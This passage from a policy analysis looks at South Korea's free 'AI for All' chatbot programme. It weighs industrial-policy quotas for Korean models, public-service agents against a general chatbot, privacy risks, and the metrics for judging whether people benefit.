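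The comparison with reading and arithmetic supports a public role, but more directly in teaching than in providing a free chatbot. Children learn to read because schools teach them, not just because books are available. In the Seoul survey, which also measured how well people understand and use AI, residents scored lowest on judging AI's answers critically, at 68.7 out of 100. Using AI more will not necessarily improve this skill, and people who trust wrong answers could be worse off.

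Free access would still help people practise what they learn. A teacher cannot easily build a course around a tool if some students reach their usage limit halfway through the lesson. AI for All and training therefore partly complement each other, but the government should not expect the chatbot to close the age gap by itself.

The plan could be justified as support for Korean industry even if people don't need another chatbot. Pranab Baruah, an AI policy expert, told Han that the programme is "essentially an industrial policy" because of its quotas for Korean models. According to 장, the government wants to create demand and have large numbers of people use these models. Lee Seung-hyun of the Korean AI company Liner argues that Korean companies lack the big foreign companies' experience with large numbers of users, even where their models perform well enough. Lee supports allowing some foreign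 models at first, because they can maintain quality while Korean companies collect data and learn to run a large service.

This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if people choose the services and the operators pass what they learn to the developers. If SK Telecom sends a question to an Upstage model to meet the quota but doesn't share the record of what went wrong, Upstage earns some income but learns little. 장 reported a worry that the results of AI for All might not feed back into the national foundation model project.

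The industrial aim can also conflict with the interests of users. Someone who needs help with a tax form wants the most reliable model, whichever country it comes from. The gap in quality is small for everyday questions but larger for agents, so this conflict may grow from 2027. DigitalToday reported that technological progress was not among the public's priorities in a survey on generative AI policy. The government will probably find it easier to win support for the programme with useful services than with AI sovereignty, though this doesn't make industrial policy wrong.

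### Public-service agents or a general chatbot

TechRadar argues that an agent that finds the benefits a family can claim and helps it apply would justify public spending better than a general-purpose chatbot. John Park, who works at the American AI startup AGI, Inc., told TechRadar that it was not rational to spend public money on an unlimited chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Park would put AI into the call centres, benefit applications and tax services that people already use.

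Other governments have mostly taken this narrower approach. Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government information, and more than 60 agencies in Singapore use a shared platform for chatbots. India mainly helps its AI industry by offering companies and researchers cheaper computing, as 장 reported. These choices are weak evidence that Korea is wrong, since few countries have companies whose own models could run a national chatbot.

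The case for the public-service agent is stronger. Foreign companies can improve their chatbots without Korean public money, but they cannot file a benefit application without access to Korean government systems. The agent's results are also easier to value. If it saves 20 minutes per application and an hour of someone's time is worth 10,000 won, each application saves time worth about 3,300 won. The service would need to handle about 75 million applications a year, or one and a half per resident, to save 250 billion won of people's time. It would need fewer if it also helped people claim money they would otherwise miss.

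Only savings beyond those from existing services should count as benefits of AI for All. If someone can already get a certificate in a minute through the AI National Secretary, getting it through AI for All saves almost nothing. New functions, such as helping a person with poor eyesight apply for benefits by phone, could be worth much more.

The general chatbot has one advantage over a separate agent. Most people apply for benefits or documents only a few times a year, so they may forget the agent exists. If they use the chatbot every day, they are more likely to ask it about a benefit. The chatbot is also cheap for ordinary questions. Combining the two therefore makes sense, provided the agent launches.

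In July, Bae said the first priority was to integrate public-service agents, which would do things foreign platforms could not, according to The Star's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). The December services are mostly chatbots, so the programme is starting with the part that is harder to justify. Public funding will be easier to justify if the benefits agent arrives in 2027 as planned.

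Agents also need stricter rules. Nik Kairinos, head of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, asked in TechRadar whether the government or the company would be responsible if an agent caused harm. Financial News argued in November that people should be able to check what permissions they have given an AI assistant and which information it has used.

Privacy could be a particular problem because the ministry has suggested that data from users' prompts could generate income. People applying for unemployment or disability benefits may have to reveal health problems or debts. Park wants operators to keep such information separate from advertising, commercial profiles and model training. Without that separation, the people who most need help may have good reason not to use the agent.

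### What would show a benefit

Many users may have moved from ChatGPT, so user numbers alone cannot establish whether the programme worked. The operators could ask new users whether they had used generative AI before and publish the answers by age. The ministry could also use its internet survey to check whether use had risen well above 14.3% among people in their sixties and 4.9% among those aged 70 or over.

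Even a large rise in generative AI use would not prove that AI for All caused it. The share of people who had used generative AI grew by 11.2 percentage points in 2025, before the programme existed. All three services open nationwide on the same day, so there will be no region without them to compare against. The ministry could still test ways of reaching non-users, for example by offering phone-based AI lessons first at randomly chosen learning centres.

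Useful measures for public-service agents would include how many applications people complete, how many contain errors, how long they take and how much money reaches people who had not claimed it before. The ministry should compare these results with those of Government24 and the AI National Secretary, not with paper forms. Sales of Korean models outside the programme would be better evidence of progress towards the industrial aim than token use, which the quota guarantees. Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru told 김 that the government should judge its AI budget by how many companies grew and what economic value they created, rather than by how much it spent.

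The metrics the ministry has announced for its reviews and subsidies mainly track usage, so a ChatGPT user who switches counts as much as a pensioner using AI for the first time. It is unclear whether the ministry has also set targets for new users, completed applications or the growth of Korean AI companies.

Haggard argues that a government can provide access by deciding to, but whether people gain depends on how AI affects their work and the decisions made about them. Haggard writes that Korea still has to build the capacity to evaluate AI's effects on hiring, credit and public services. The 2027 budget proposal doubled spending on AI safety technology to 15.2 billion won, but that money is not specifically for measuring what people gain from AI for All.
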